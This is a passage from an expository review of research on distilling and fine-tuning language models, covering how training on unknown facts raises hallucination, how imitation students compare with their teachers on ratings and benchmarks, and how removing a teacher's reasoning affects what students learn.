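Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 design on open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model used to answer that question correctly. In their smallest model, accuracy on held-out known facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

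They then tested whether the model had learned a general habit of guessing, run out of capacity, or overwritten facts stored in a similar form by teaching it the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by no more than 4 points, whether there were a thousand new facts or a million.

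Accuracy fell more when the names were more realistic. With 10,000 new facts, it fell by 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 for names with two identifier parts, 7.2 for names with one, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. Before any fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the more realistic names were also more similar to those of real cities.

A simple model of memory explains why similarity should matter. Let a vector k stand for each subject and a vector u for each answer. One training step on new fact j, with answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

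δ = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors, while an identifier has little effect on Milan. The chance of forgetting an old fact rises with S, the sum of squared overlaps over all the new facts.

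The theory works better for ranking cases than for predicting amounts. The measured similarity to real cities was 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for realistic names. Putting these values directly into the formula gives S ≈ 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 realistic names, yet the realistic names did more harm. The overlap that matters must be much smaller for identifiers than the measured similarity. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative.

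They also argue that a purely behavioural explanation does not easily account for the identifier result, since both models practised giving answers they had no basis for. The result is good evidence that most of the lost accuracy on known facts comes from interference. It is weaker evidence against Schulman, because a model can easily tell an identifier from a city and might have learned to guess only for identifiers. The test also used only places the model knew. Interference and guessing can both occur, and Kang's trivia experiment is the better test of guessing.

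The interference can mostly be avoided. The researchers first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained the model on the rest, penalising it when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. When they instead updated only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, the model learned the question format and kept its old knowledge but learned only 1% of the new facts.

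### Larger models, repetition and worked answers

Most of these experiments use small models, which might be unusually fragile. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used models with up to 32 billion parameters in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first trained the models on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, many of them reworded up to 50 times. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions about half of those 2,000 people and tested them on the other half. In each comparison, the fine-tuning questions about one kind of fact, such as birth years, were all about the 1,000 people left out of the biographies.

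| Model | Passes through the data | Fall on the same kind of fact | Fall on the other kinds | Fall on real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 52% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 49% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 50% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 81% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 74% | 3% | 10% |

The falls are relative to the accuracy of a model trained only on known people, so a drop from 50% to 25% counts as a 50% fall. Training settings differed between the models, so we can't safely conclude that larger models suffer more, but size clearly didn't protect them. These models may have been easier to damage than a model whose long pretraining had included each fact in many contexts.

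The first row also shows that stopping early does not always prevent the damage, since a single pass halved accuracy on the affected kind of fact. The mix of data seems to explain this. Accuracy declined slowly at first when Dang and colleagues kept some known people in the affected category, but when they removed all of them, even a small number of unknown people severely reduced it. A teacher's data might be riskiest on a narrow topic the student knows nothing about, even if that topic makes up little of the training set.

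Including reasoning steps in the target text didn't prevent the damage. In some tasks the text first stated a fact about a person and then reasoned from it, as in "Darreus Hsiao's major is Dentistry. Dentistry belongs to Medicine." The student could follow the second step but had no way to derive the first. In a harder task, it had to recall a person's major and write out every other letter of the major's first word. After training on people it did not know, its accuracy on this task fell from 71% to 14%. On two other reasoning tasks that required the same majors, accuracy was 79% and 80%, slightly higher than before.

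The student therefore still had the facts, but failed to use them when a question resembled those it had learned to answer without knowledge. However, accuracy on direct questions about people's subjects did fall, from 30% to 19%. Across the reasoning tasks, damage depended more on a question's wording than on its meaning. It averaged 19% for questions with similar wording and the same meaning, 17% for those with similar wording but a different meaning, and only 7% for those with the same meaning but different wording. This looks more like a learned habit than erased knowledge, and fits Schulman's account better than the identifier experiment does.

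A simple fix supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a model on unknown facts first and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and shuffling the same examples together worked less well. The fix helped even with kinds of fact that the final examples didn't cover, so it wasn't simply reteaching the lost answers.

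Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also found that fine-tuning can add facts, but slowly. When they fine-tuned models on new people, the models quickly lost knowledge about old ones and learned about the new ones more slowly. Mixing old facts back in only partly helped. During the original training, models became overconfident about people they had never seen at the same time as they learned about the people in the training data. This agrees with the evidence that hallucination begins before any distillation.

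### From database answers to a teacher's answers

The answers in nearly all these training sets came from databases or people rather than a teacher model. This hardly matters for testing the mechanism, because the loss is the same whoever wrote the target. But an experiment in which half the examples are isolated unknown facts is a poor guide to the size of the effect in practical distillation. A teacher's outputs may contain few facts that the student lacks, or spread them through long explanations, and much of the text may teach mathematics or programming.

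Kaplan and colleagues provide a more realistic case. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca data, whose responses came from an OpenAI model, and tested it on separate facts that it knew well before fine-tuning. Its factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below its own starting level. On a test of instruction-following, a judge model preferred its responses 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8%. With the penalty for moving away from a frozen copy, the student did slightly better on instructions and ended with higher factual accuracy than it started with. However, the researchers measured instruction-following after four passes and factual accuracy at the end of training, so the two scores come from different points in training.

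That experiment used a teacher's text, but it counted forgotten facts, not invented ones. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about overconfidence from a different set-up. The same model was both student and teacher, but, as in the box game, the teacher had information the student couldn't see, such as an expert's demonstration. The student wrote an answer and stated its confidence, and training then moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

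| Student and task | Stated confidence, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 90%, 97% | 31%, 49% | 59, 48 points |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97%, 100% | 65%, 68% | 32, 32 points |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 83%, 88% | 34%, 45% | 49, 43 points |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91%, 98% | 54%, 68% | 37, 31 points |

Distillation raised the students' stated confidence in every case, but it raised their accuracy more, so the gap between the two narrowed, though on Qwen's tool use only from 32.4 to 32.0 points. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe distillation as making overconfidence worse. The students were badly overconfident before distillation, and most of that overconfidence remained. In one case, distillation also made the confidence figures almost useless. On tool use, the chance that a right answer from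 Qwen had a strictly higher figure than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because Qwen now stated near-certainty about every answer. For Olmo, the same measure rose from 35% to 50%.

The researchers corrected much of this without giving up the gains in skill. They kept the teacher's method in the training text but replaced the confidence figure with the student's own success rate, measured over several attempts at each question. Qwen's gap on tool use shrank from 32 points to less than 1, and its accuracy was 71%. This applies the idea behind relabelling unknown facts with "I don't know" to tasks that require skill.

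These students learned from the teacher's probabilities and had to state a number, so the results may not carry over to ordinary prose. Some evidence also suggests that imitation is not the main source of overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of confidence in six leading models, cites a 2026 finding by Xie and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning tends towards calibration, where confidence matches accuracy, while methods that optimise a reward produce overconfidence. If that holds generally, a student that imitates a reward-trained teacher could still pick up the teacher's overconfident manner, since a model calibrated to its training text is not necessarily calibrated to the truth.

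## Comparing imitation models with their teachers on ratings and benchmarks

Most of the fact-learning experiments did not use a teacher model. The best-known evidence about students that learned from a teacher dates from 2023, when several groups trained small open models on text from OpenAI's models and compared the students with their teachers.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described one of the first imitation models, which the researchers built at Stanford for less than $600. They started from 175 instructions and answers written by people, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. But they also found that Alpaca hallucinated often, even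 compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city stopped being the capital in 1974.

*Vicuna* (2023), from the research group LMSYS, introduced a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA student trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS announced this as more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, while calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the original LLaMA 13B in the same way, LLaMA got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%. If a model that often fails to follow instructions can get about three quarters of Vicuna's score, a model with 92% of ChatGPT's score could still be much less capable than ChatGPT. LMSYS noted that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code, and that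 Vicuna was weak at both.

### The Berkeley experiments

Results like these persuaded many people that open models would soon match proprietary ones. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this belief and gave the sceptical view its name.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes fine-tuning three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. The data came from about 50,000 shared dialogues, 27,000 answers in a public collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord, and covered many kinds of task, including fiction, coding, general questions and brainstorming. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at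 least as good as ChatGPT's.

On benchmarks, by contrast, students trained on the broad data did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. This was true of all four benchmarks used. The researchers first used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programs that have to pass tests) and Natural Questions (factual questions with short answers). *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), the peer-reviewed version, added GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Increasing the data to 150 million tokens barely helped.

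They also trained students on narrower data. For factual questions, they gave ChatGPT examples from the Natural Questions validation set and had it write 6,000 similar questions with bare answers. For summarisation, they collected its summaries of 200,000 Reddit passages and tested the students on news articles. The table gives the share of the gap to ChatGPT that each student closed, which is

(student after training − untouched student) / (teacher − untouched student)

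| Base model | ChatGPT text used in training | Natural Questions, % correct | Gap closed | News summaries, word-overlap score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | – | 22.1 | – |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | – | 27.3 | – |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
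| ChatGPT | – | 31 | – | 39.9 | – |

The students trained on targeted data made real progress towards matching their teacher on both tasks. Even the broad data improved summaries, which fits Goldberg's view that the hallucination argument does not apply to summarising.

The factual scores are harder to interpret. Training on 6,000 short answers is unlikely to have taught the 13B student many of the facts in a separate test. It more likely taught the student to answer in the form the test accepts and to make better use of what it had learned in pretraining. Format may also explain some of the loss from broad data, since a student trained to write paragraphs can lose a point on Natural Questions by putting the right name in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks, though the interference found in later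 fact-learning experiments could also have contributed. They cite Schulman's prediction with approval, but their study supports it only indirectly because they didn't measure how often students invented an answer where the base model would have declined.

The comparison also doesn't show how much students lose when a teacher's reasoning is hidden, because ChatGPT in early 2023 wrote no separate trace before its answers. The students saw everything their teacher wrote, so a missing trace didn't cause their shortfall.

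### More data or a better base model

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should focus on improving base models rather than collecting more imitation data. In their experiments, accuracy rose steadily with the size of the student model but hardly at all with the amount of ChatGPT text.

Part of that rise comes from the base models rather than the teacher. On Natural Questions, the 13B student trained on broad imitation data beat the 7B one by 5 points, but the 13B base model already beat the 7B base model by 3. The smallest student also came from an older family of models, so the trend reflects both size and the quality of the original training. Imitation data targeted at the task added 5 points to the 7B model and 7 points to the 13B model, more than the 3 points gained by nearly doubling the number of parameters.

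Comparing a trained student only with its teacher can be misleading. On Natural Questions, the targeted 13B student finished 4 points behind ChatGPT, but it had gained 7 points from training. The gap to the teacher matters to someone choosing which model to use, but measuring what training changed requires the student's score before imitation training.

Gudibande and colleagues also tested the base models without fine-tuning, which makes their study much more informative than the earlier ratings. For most benchmarks, they put example questions and answers in the prompt. These examples showed the base models the expected format, so fine-tuning couldn't raise scores much just by teaching it.

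The Berkeley researchers' doubts about scale depended on the data that academics could collect. They argued that broad imitation might need a dataset much closer in size to the original training data, and didn't know whether anyone could assemble one. The campaigns of 2026 were far larger than anything they tried. If the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain about a thousand times as many tokens as the largest Berkeley dataset. We can't infer what happens at that scale from the flat curves of 2023.

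### Why raters missed the errors

One of the Berkeley prompts asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model using the rewards it happened to receive. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes the learning signal less noisy. ChatGPT's answer explained this mostly correctly. The student's answer had the same layout, with an introduction, a numbered list and a final paragraph starting with "Overall". But it said that standard REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action", although REINFORCE has no critic, and most of its other claims were also wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to prefer either answer.

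Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the 13B student's style matched ChatGPT's. The last column shows how closely two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt matched each other, which is a rough upper limit for the student.

| Measure | Untouched LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
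| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student model matched ChatGPT's authoritative tone before it had learned when to use lists.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) showed why such a tone matters. The researchers told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, had crowd workers who couldn't see those instructions mark any errors, and checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. A separate group of workers rated overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an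 answer sounded. This correlation doesn't prove that tone caused the high ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident, but the error counts show that people rely on tone when facts are hard to check.

GPT-4 was no more reliable as a judge than the crowdworkers. Its ratings of the Berkeley imitation models followed the same trends as theirs, though it chose ChatGPT's outputs slightly more often.

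The ratings and the benchmarks disagreed partly because they covered different tasks, not only because the raters were fooled. Gudibande and colleagues left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, while the benchmarks concentrated on knowledge, code and mathematics. Many everyday requests need little of these. For example, when someone wants help inventing the capital city of an elven kingdom, an imitation model's clear and lively answer may really be as good as ChatGPT's.

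Separating style from substance is still difficult. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous answers from two models. Answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary won more often, even after controlling for which model wrote them. The individual effects were small. For example, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, or a 53% chance in an otherwise even contest. But adjusting for style, length and language together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and one of them by 48.

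Even so, when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that it was a better measure of capability. A longer or better organised answer may also be more complete, so adjusting for style can remove some real quality.

### What imitation did transfer

The students in the Berkeley study learned more from their teacher, ChatGPT, than how to format answers. They stayed on task, whereas the base models often ignored instructions. They also became less likely to produce toxic text in response to prompts designed to elicit it, because they learned to decline such requests much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave this way, and the students acquired some of that behaviour without going through the same training.

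A company with a strong base model could therefore save a lot of effort by copying a competitor's manner and safety behaviour. The 2024 version of the paper puts more emphasis on this benefit, though its central findings are the same. In the abstract of the first version, imitation is "a false promise". In the later abstract, it is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic text, but falls short of its full promise.

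### Two other answers from 2023

In June 2023, Microsoft researchers presented Orca, a LLaMA 13B student meant to learn more from its teachers by training on more detailed answers. They collected about five million answers from ChatGPT and a million from GPT-4, instructing both models to explain their answers or work step by step. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna 13B and about as high as ChatGPT, but well below GPT-4.

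Orca and Vicuna started from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from their training. Orca is therefore good evidence against the idea that imitation can only transfer style. It is weaker evidence about the effect of explanations, because Orca also had more than 80 times as many examples as Vicuna and a stronger teacher for some of them. The explanations were worked answers that the teachers wrote on request, so Orca doesn't show that a student needs a hidden reasoning trace.

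In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Of these, 750 came from online forums and guides, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time. Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

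LIMA was trained on 1,000 mostly human-written examples, so it hardly depended on a teacher model. Zhou and colleagues also trained a 65B version of Alpaca on the full 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, and crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. If a model that hardly used a teacher can earn better ratings than one trained on a teacher's outputs, high ratings are poor evidence that a student has gained its teacher's abilities.

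But LIMA's evidence also came from ratings. The researchers concluded that the model had most of its abilities before fine-tuning, without testing it on the kind of benchmark that had exposed the weaknesses of the Berkeley imitation models.

### Later tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did better on questions that required combining several facts, where it preferred the more accurate model 57% to 20%.

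The researchers then sorted the mistakes of students trained on different amounts of data. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full 7,500. Across several tasks and model families, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

with a different b for each case. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. (The formula can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

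These results are strong evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough to bring out everything a model can do. They don't show whether the students gained new reasoning ability or got better at using the ability they already had, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. The mathematics training and test problems also came from the same source.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything that produces h in the base versions of Llama 2 and trained only a change to W, so that the output probabilities moved towards those of Meta's chat version. This student can learn to prefer different words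 but can't change how it processes the question.

The restricted students matched the chat models' scores on safety and toxicity. On GSM8K, the 7B student's score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the 7B chat model. The 13B student's score rose from 6.6% to 22.6%, compared with 32.4% for the 13B chat model. On average, the students recovered 58% of the chat models' gains in mathematics and 78% of their gains in truthfulness.

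One problem was to find the total cost of three dozen donuts, two dozen cupcakes and six dozen cheesecakes, each at a different price per dozen. The base model added the three prices without multiplying by the quantities. The restricted student copied the chat model's step-by-step layout and correctly calculated the costs as $204, $160 and $330, but it added them up to $894 instead of $694, the total the chat model gave. The layout had helped the student to multiply before adding, so imitating "style" improved part of the student's mathematics, but it didn't make the addition reliable.

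Whether such findings refute the hypothesis depends on what it means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition based on how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

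The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, many tasks need only a short program instead of a very long one. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

None of the three base models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K without help, but a program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. At such lengths, the best programs were mostly compressed prompts. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones did little better.

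This makes the hypothesis more precise but easier to satisfy, because it no longer implies that a small amount of data brings a model to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score. They accept that the last few points may take far more information, so their results are compatible with the steady gains Raghavendra and colleagues found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that the developers' full post-training raised the best GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. This may overstate the change, because the post-training data included GSM8K training problems.

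The half-kilobyte result shows why testers have to give the undistilled model a good prompt before concluding that a student learned a skill from its teacher's text. Otherwise, they might credit training for a rise from 30% to 70% that a good prompt alone would have produced.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (November 2026) reports that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and that the model's reasoning improved during later reinforcement learning. The study leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

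### Stronger students and the missing baseline

The 2023 students started from models that often couldn't follow an instruction. Today's students are usually much more capable before they train on a teacher's outputs, so imitation can build on abilities they already have, though it also has less to add.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found that distillation can even make students worse. They reran earlier experiments in which Qwen2.5 students, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, learned from the written reasoning of other Qwen models on mathematics problems. The original studies had compared students of different teachers to find out whether a teacher can be too strong for a small student, but had left out the students' scores before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues added those scores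 and found that most of the distilled students did worse on five mathematics benchmarks than they had before training, so the earlier work had largely compared how much different teachers harmed their students.

The training text in these experiments contained full reasoning, in some cases the long traces of a reasoning model, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. So neither missing steps nor wrong answers explain the decline. The students had already been through extensive instruction training, and the new text may have been worse than their earlier training data, or just different. Students that received fewer weight updates declined less, which suggests that overtraining was part of the problem, but Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open.

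The researchers then chose 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the students had more to learn, with the teachers leading the untouched students by more than 30 points on average. They gave every model the same worked examples in its prompt. The distilled students now beat the untouched ones in most cases. Distillation helped consistently on 11 tasks in the comparison of a 14B with a 72B teacher, and on 10 in the comparison of a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length. When two teachers differed greatly in ability, the better one's students were at least as good as the other's. The better teacher's main advantage seems to have been that it solved more of the training problems and so supplied more examples.

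This is decent evidence that students can acquire skills from a teacher's text, though the training and test questions came from the same tasks and most results rest on a single run. Together with the mathematics result, it also suggests that studies of imitation disagree so much because a student gains most when the teacher's text covers something it can't yet do. The Berkeley student models showed the same on a smaller scale with their targeted data. Finding out whether the reasoning in the teacher's text was necessary requires training the same student with and without it.

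Style still transfers more easily than accuracy in some recent work. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes students with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise text, and uses the same gap-closing measure as the table above. The distilled student closed 92% of the gap between the untouched student and the teacher on summary length, but only 12% on faithfulness to the source. Comparing it only with the teacher would have shown the large shortfall in faithfulness but missed the small improvement.

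## Training the same student with and without the reasoning

A matched comparison trains copies of one student on the same questions and changes only the target text. Several groups published such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Most of them cut the target down to a bare answer, which removes more than a provider usually hides, because a customer who can't see a model's trace usually still gets a worked answer. Their results are therefore close to a worst case for output-only training. In some of these comparisons, even the better student was trained only on worked answers, not traces.

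### Bare answers to Bangla word problems

*MathShikkha* describes one of the most careful comparisons. The researchers collected 1,436 mathematics problems in Bangla, kept 291 for testing and used 1,030 of the rest to train four students with 4 to 7 billion parameters each. They trained one copy of each student to write only the answer, and another to write a worked solution in Bangla followed by the answer. GPT-5.4 wrote these solutions on request, in about 54 words on average, and the students did not see any hidden reasoning trace behind them.

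The researchers tested both copies on the 291 held-out problems and on up to 432 others from BanglaMATH, a collection taken from Bangladeshi school textbooks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Student | Same collection: untouched | Bare | Worked | Textbooks: untouched | Bare | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.1 | 49.5 | 47.4 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 28.2 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 58.5 | 37.7 | 65.8 |
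| Mathstral-7B | 6.2 | 48.8 | 43.6 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 49.8 |
| GanitLLM-4B | 12.4 | 29.6 | 48.1 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 72.1 |

On problems from the same collection, the three larger students did slightly worse with worked answers than with bare ones. None of these differences is statistically significant, but 291 questions are too few to rule out a real difference of several points. The 95% interval for Qwen runs from −8.6 to +4.8 points. When the researchers trained Qwen again with a different random seed, it scored 11 points higher with bare answers, a significant difference. Only GanitLLM, the smallest student, did better with worked answers, by 18.56 points.

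The result reversed on the textbook problems. All four students scored higher when trained on worked answers than on bare answers, by 20.1 to 28.1 points. Training on bare answers lowered three students' scores by 21 to 22 points and left Mathstral's about the same, while training on worked answers kept scores close to their starting level or raised them. Bare-answer training may have taught templates that work only within one collection. The researchers removed duplicates from their own collection, but they checked only the textbook problems for training templates with different numbers filled in.

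Two of the researchers also graded the steps in 130 outputs from students before and after training on worked answers. An outside expert settled their disagreements. On a scale from 0 to 2, logical validity averaged 1.00 before training and 0.94 after, a difference well within what chance could produce. The clearest change was in language, with 99% of outputs mostly in English before training and 92% mostly in Bangla after.

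Of the graded outputs, 34.6% reached the right answer by valid reasoning and 15.4% reached it by invalid reasoning, so about three in ten right answers came from faulty reasoning. The 15.4% is a share of all outputs, not of correct answers as the paper's conclusion states. The graders checked only problems from the same collection, where worked answers had mostly brought no advantage over bare ones. The steps may have been sounder on the textbook problems.

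### Why removing the steps hurt mathematics and not code

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways a provider could alter its model's outputs to make them less useful to a distiller. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode off, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 10,000 training prompts included 3,000 on mathematics and 3,000 on programming. One alteration removed the teacher's steps, leaving only the answer for mathematics and the code without explanatory comments for programming.

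The table shows this change and some of the others. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval+ has 164 short programming tasks, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a judge model rates from 1 to 10.

| Text the student learned from | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's full answers | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Full answers, freely reworded | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 |
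| 30% of answers replaced by wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 |
| Steps removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |

Removing the steps more than halved the student's score in mathematics. Its programming score rose by only four tasks out of 164, which could easily be chance. Rewording the solutions did not lower its mathematics score, so the student had learned more than the teacher's phrasing.

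Jiang suggests that code was unaffected because it already contains the logic of the solution. The earlier problem, counting the numbers from 1 to 98 that are divisible by 3 or by 7, shows how. A one-line Python program solves it:

`sum(n % 3 == 0 or n % 7 == 0 for n in range(1, 99))`

A student that writes this line has written down a method for counting, and the computer does the counting. Deleting a comment from the code leaves that method intact, whereas deleting the steps of a mathematical solution leaves only the final answer, such as "42". The programming half of the experiment therefore still used worked answers. The code should make up for less of the missing reasoning when a program's method is hard to find.

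Missing baseline scores make the contrast harder to interpret. Jiang reports that 31.4% is well below the untouched student's score in mathematics, but doesn't give that score or the one for programming. If the untouched student could already write most of these short functions, there was little programming skill to gain or lose.

Removing the reasoning also seems to have damaged the mathematical answers. When Jiang applied the same removal to the teacher's outputs on MATH-500, their accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, while on HumanEval+ it fell only from 98.8% to about 91%. If the training targets were damaged in the same way, many of them no longer contained the right answer. Replacing 30% of the full answers with wrong ones lowered the student's mathematics score by only about a point, so a moderate number of errors does little harm when the steps are included. Errors may do more harm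 when the student is trained on answers alone, and the targets without reasoning may have contained far more of them.

### Web agents that learn actions without reasons

A web agent is a model that carries out tasks on websites, such as finding an order or editing a record. At each step it sees the page and chooses an action. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 tasks on six kinds of site and kept the 2,322 attempts that a judge model considered successful. These attempts gave 16,353 training steps, each with about a thousand characters of reasoning followed by an action. They used Qwen3.5-9B as the student and tested it on 381 new tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses the same sites.

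| Training text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | 31.0% |
| Reasoning and action | 41.5% |
| Action only | 33.6% |
| Reasoning cut at 500 characters, and action | 31.0% |
| Reasoning cut at 250 characters, and action | 26.8% |
| Reasoning and action from a teacher with a high thinking budget | 24.4% |

Without the reasoning, the student trains only on the teacher's actions. These are close to a bare answer, although a series of actions does show part of the method. Training on actions alone raised the student's score by 2.6 points, but that is only about ten tasks and may be chance. Training with the reasoning included raised it by 10.5 points, so about three quarters of that gain depended on the reasoning.

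Students trained on cut-off reasoning did worse than the student trained on none. Lù and Reddy suggest that they learned to stop in the middle of a thought. The result is fairly convincing for the student whose reasoning was cut at 250 characters, which completed about 26 fewer tasks than the student trained without reasoning. With a 500-character limit, the difference is again only ten tasks. Because the text was cut at a fixed length in both cases, these results are a poor guide to what a student could learn from a reasoning summary, which reaches a conclusion.

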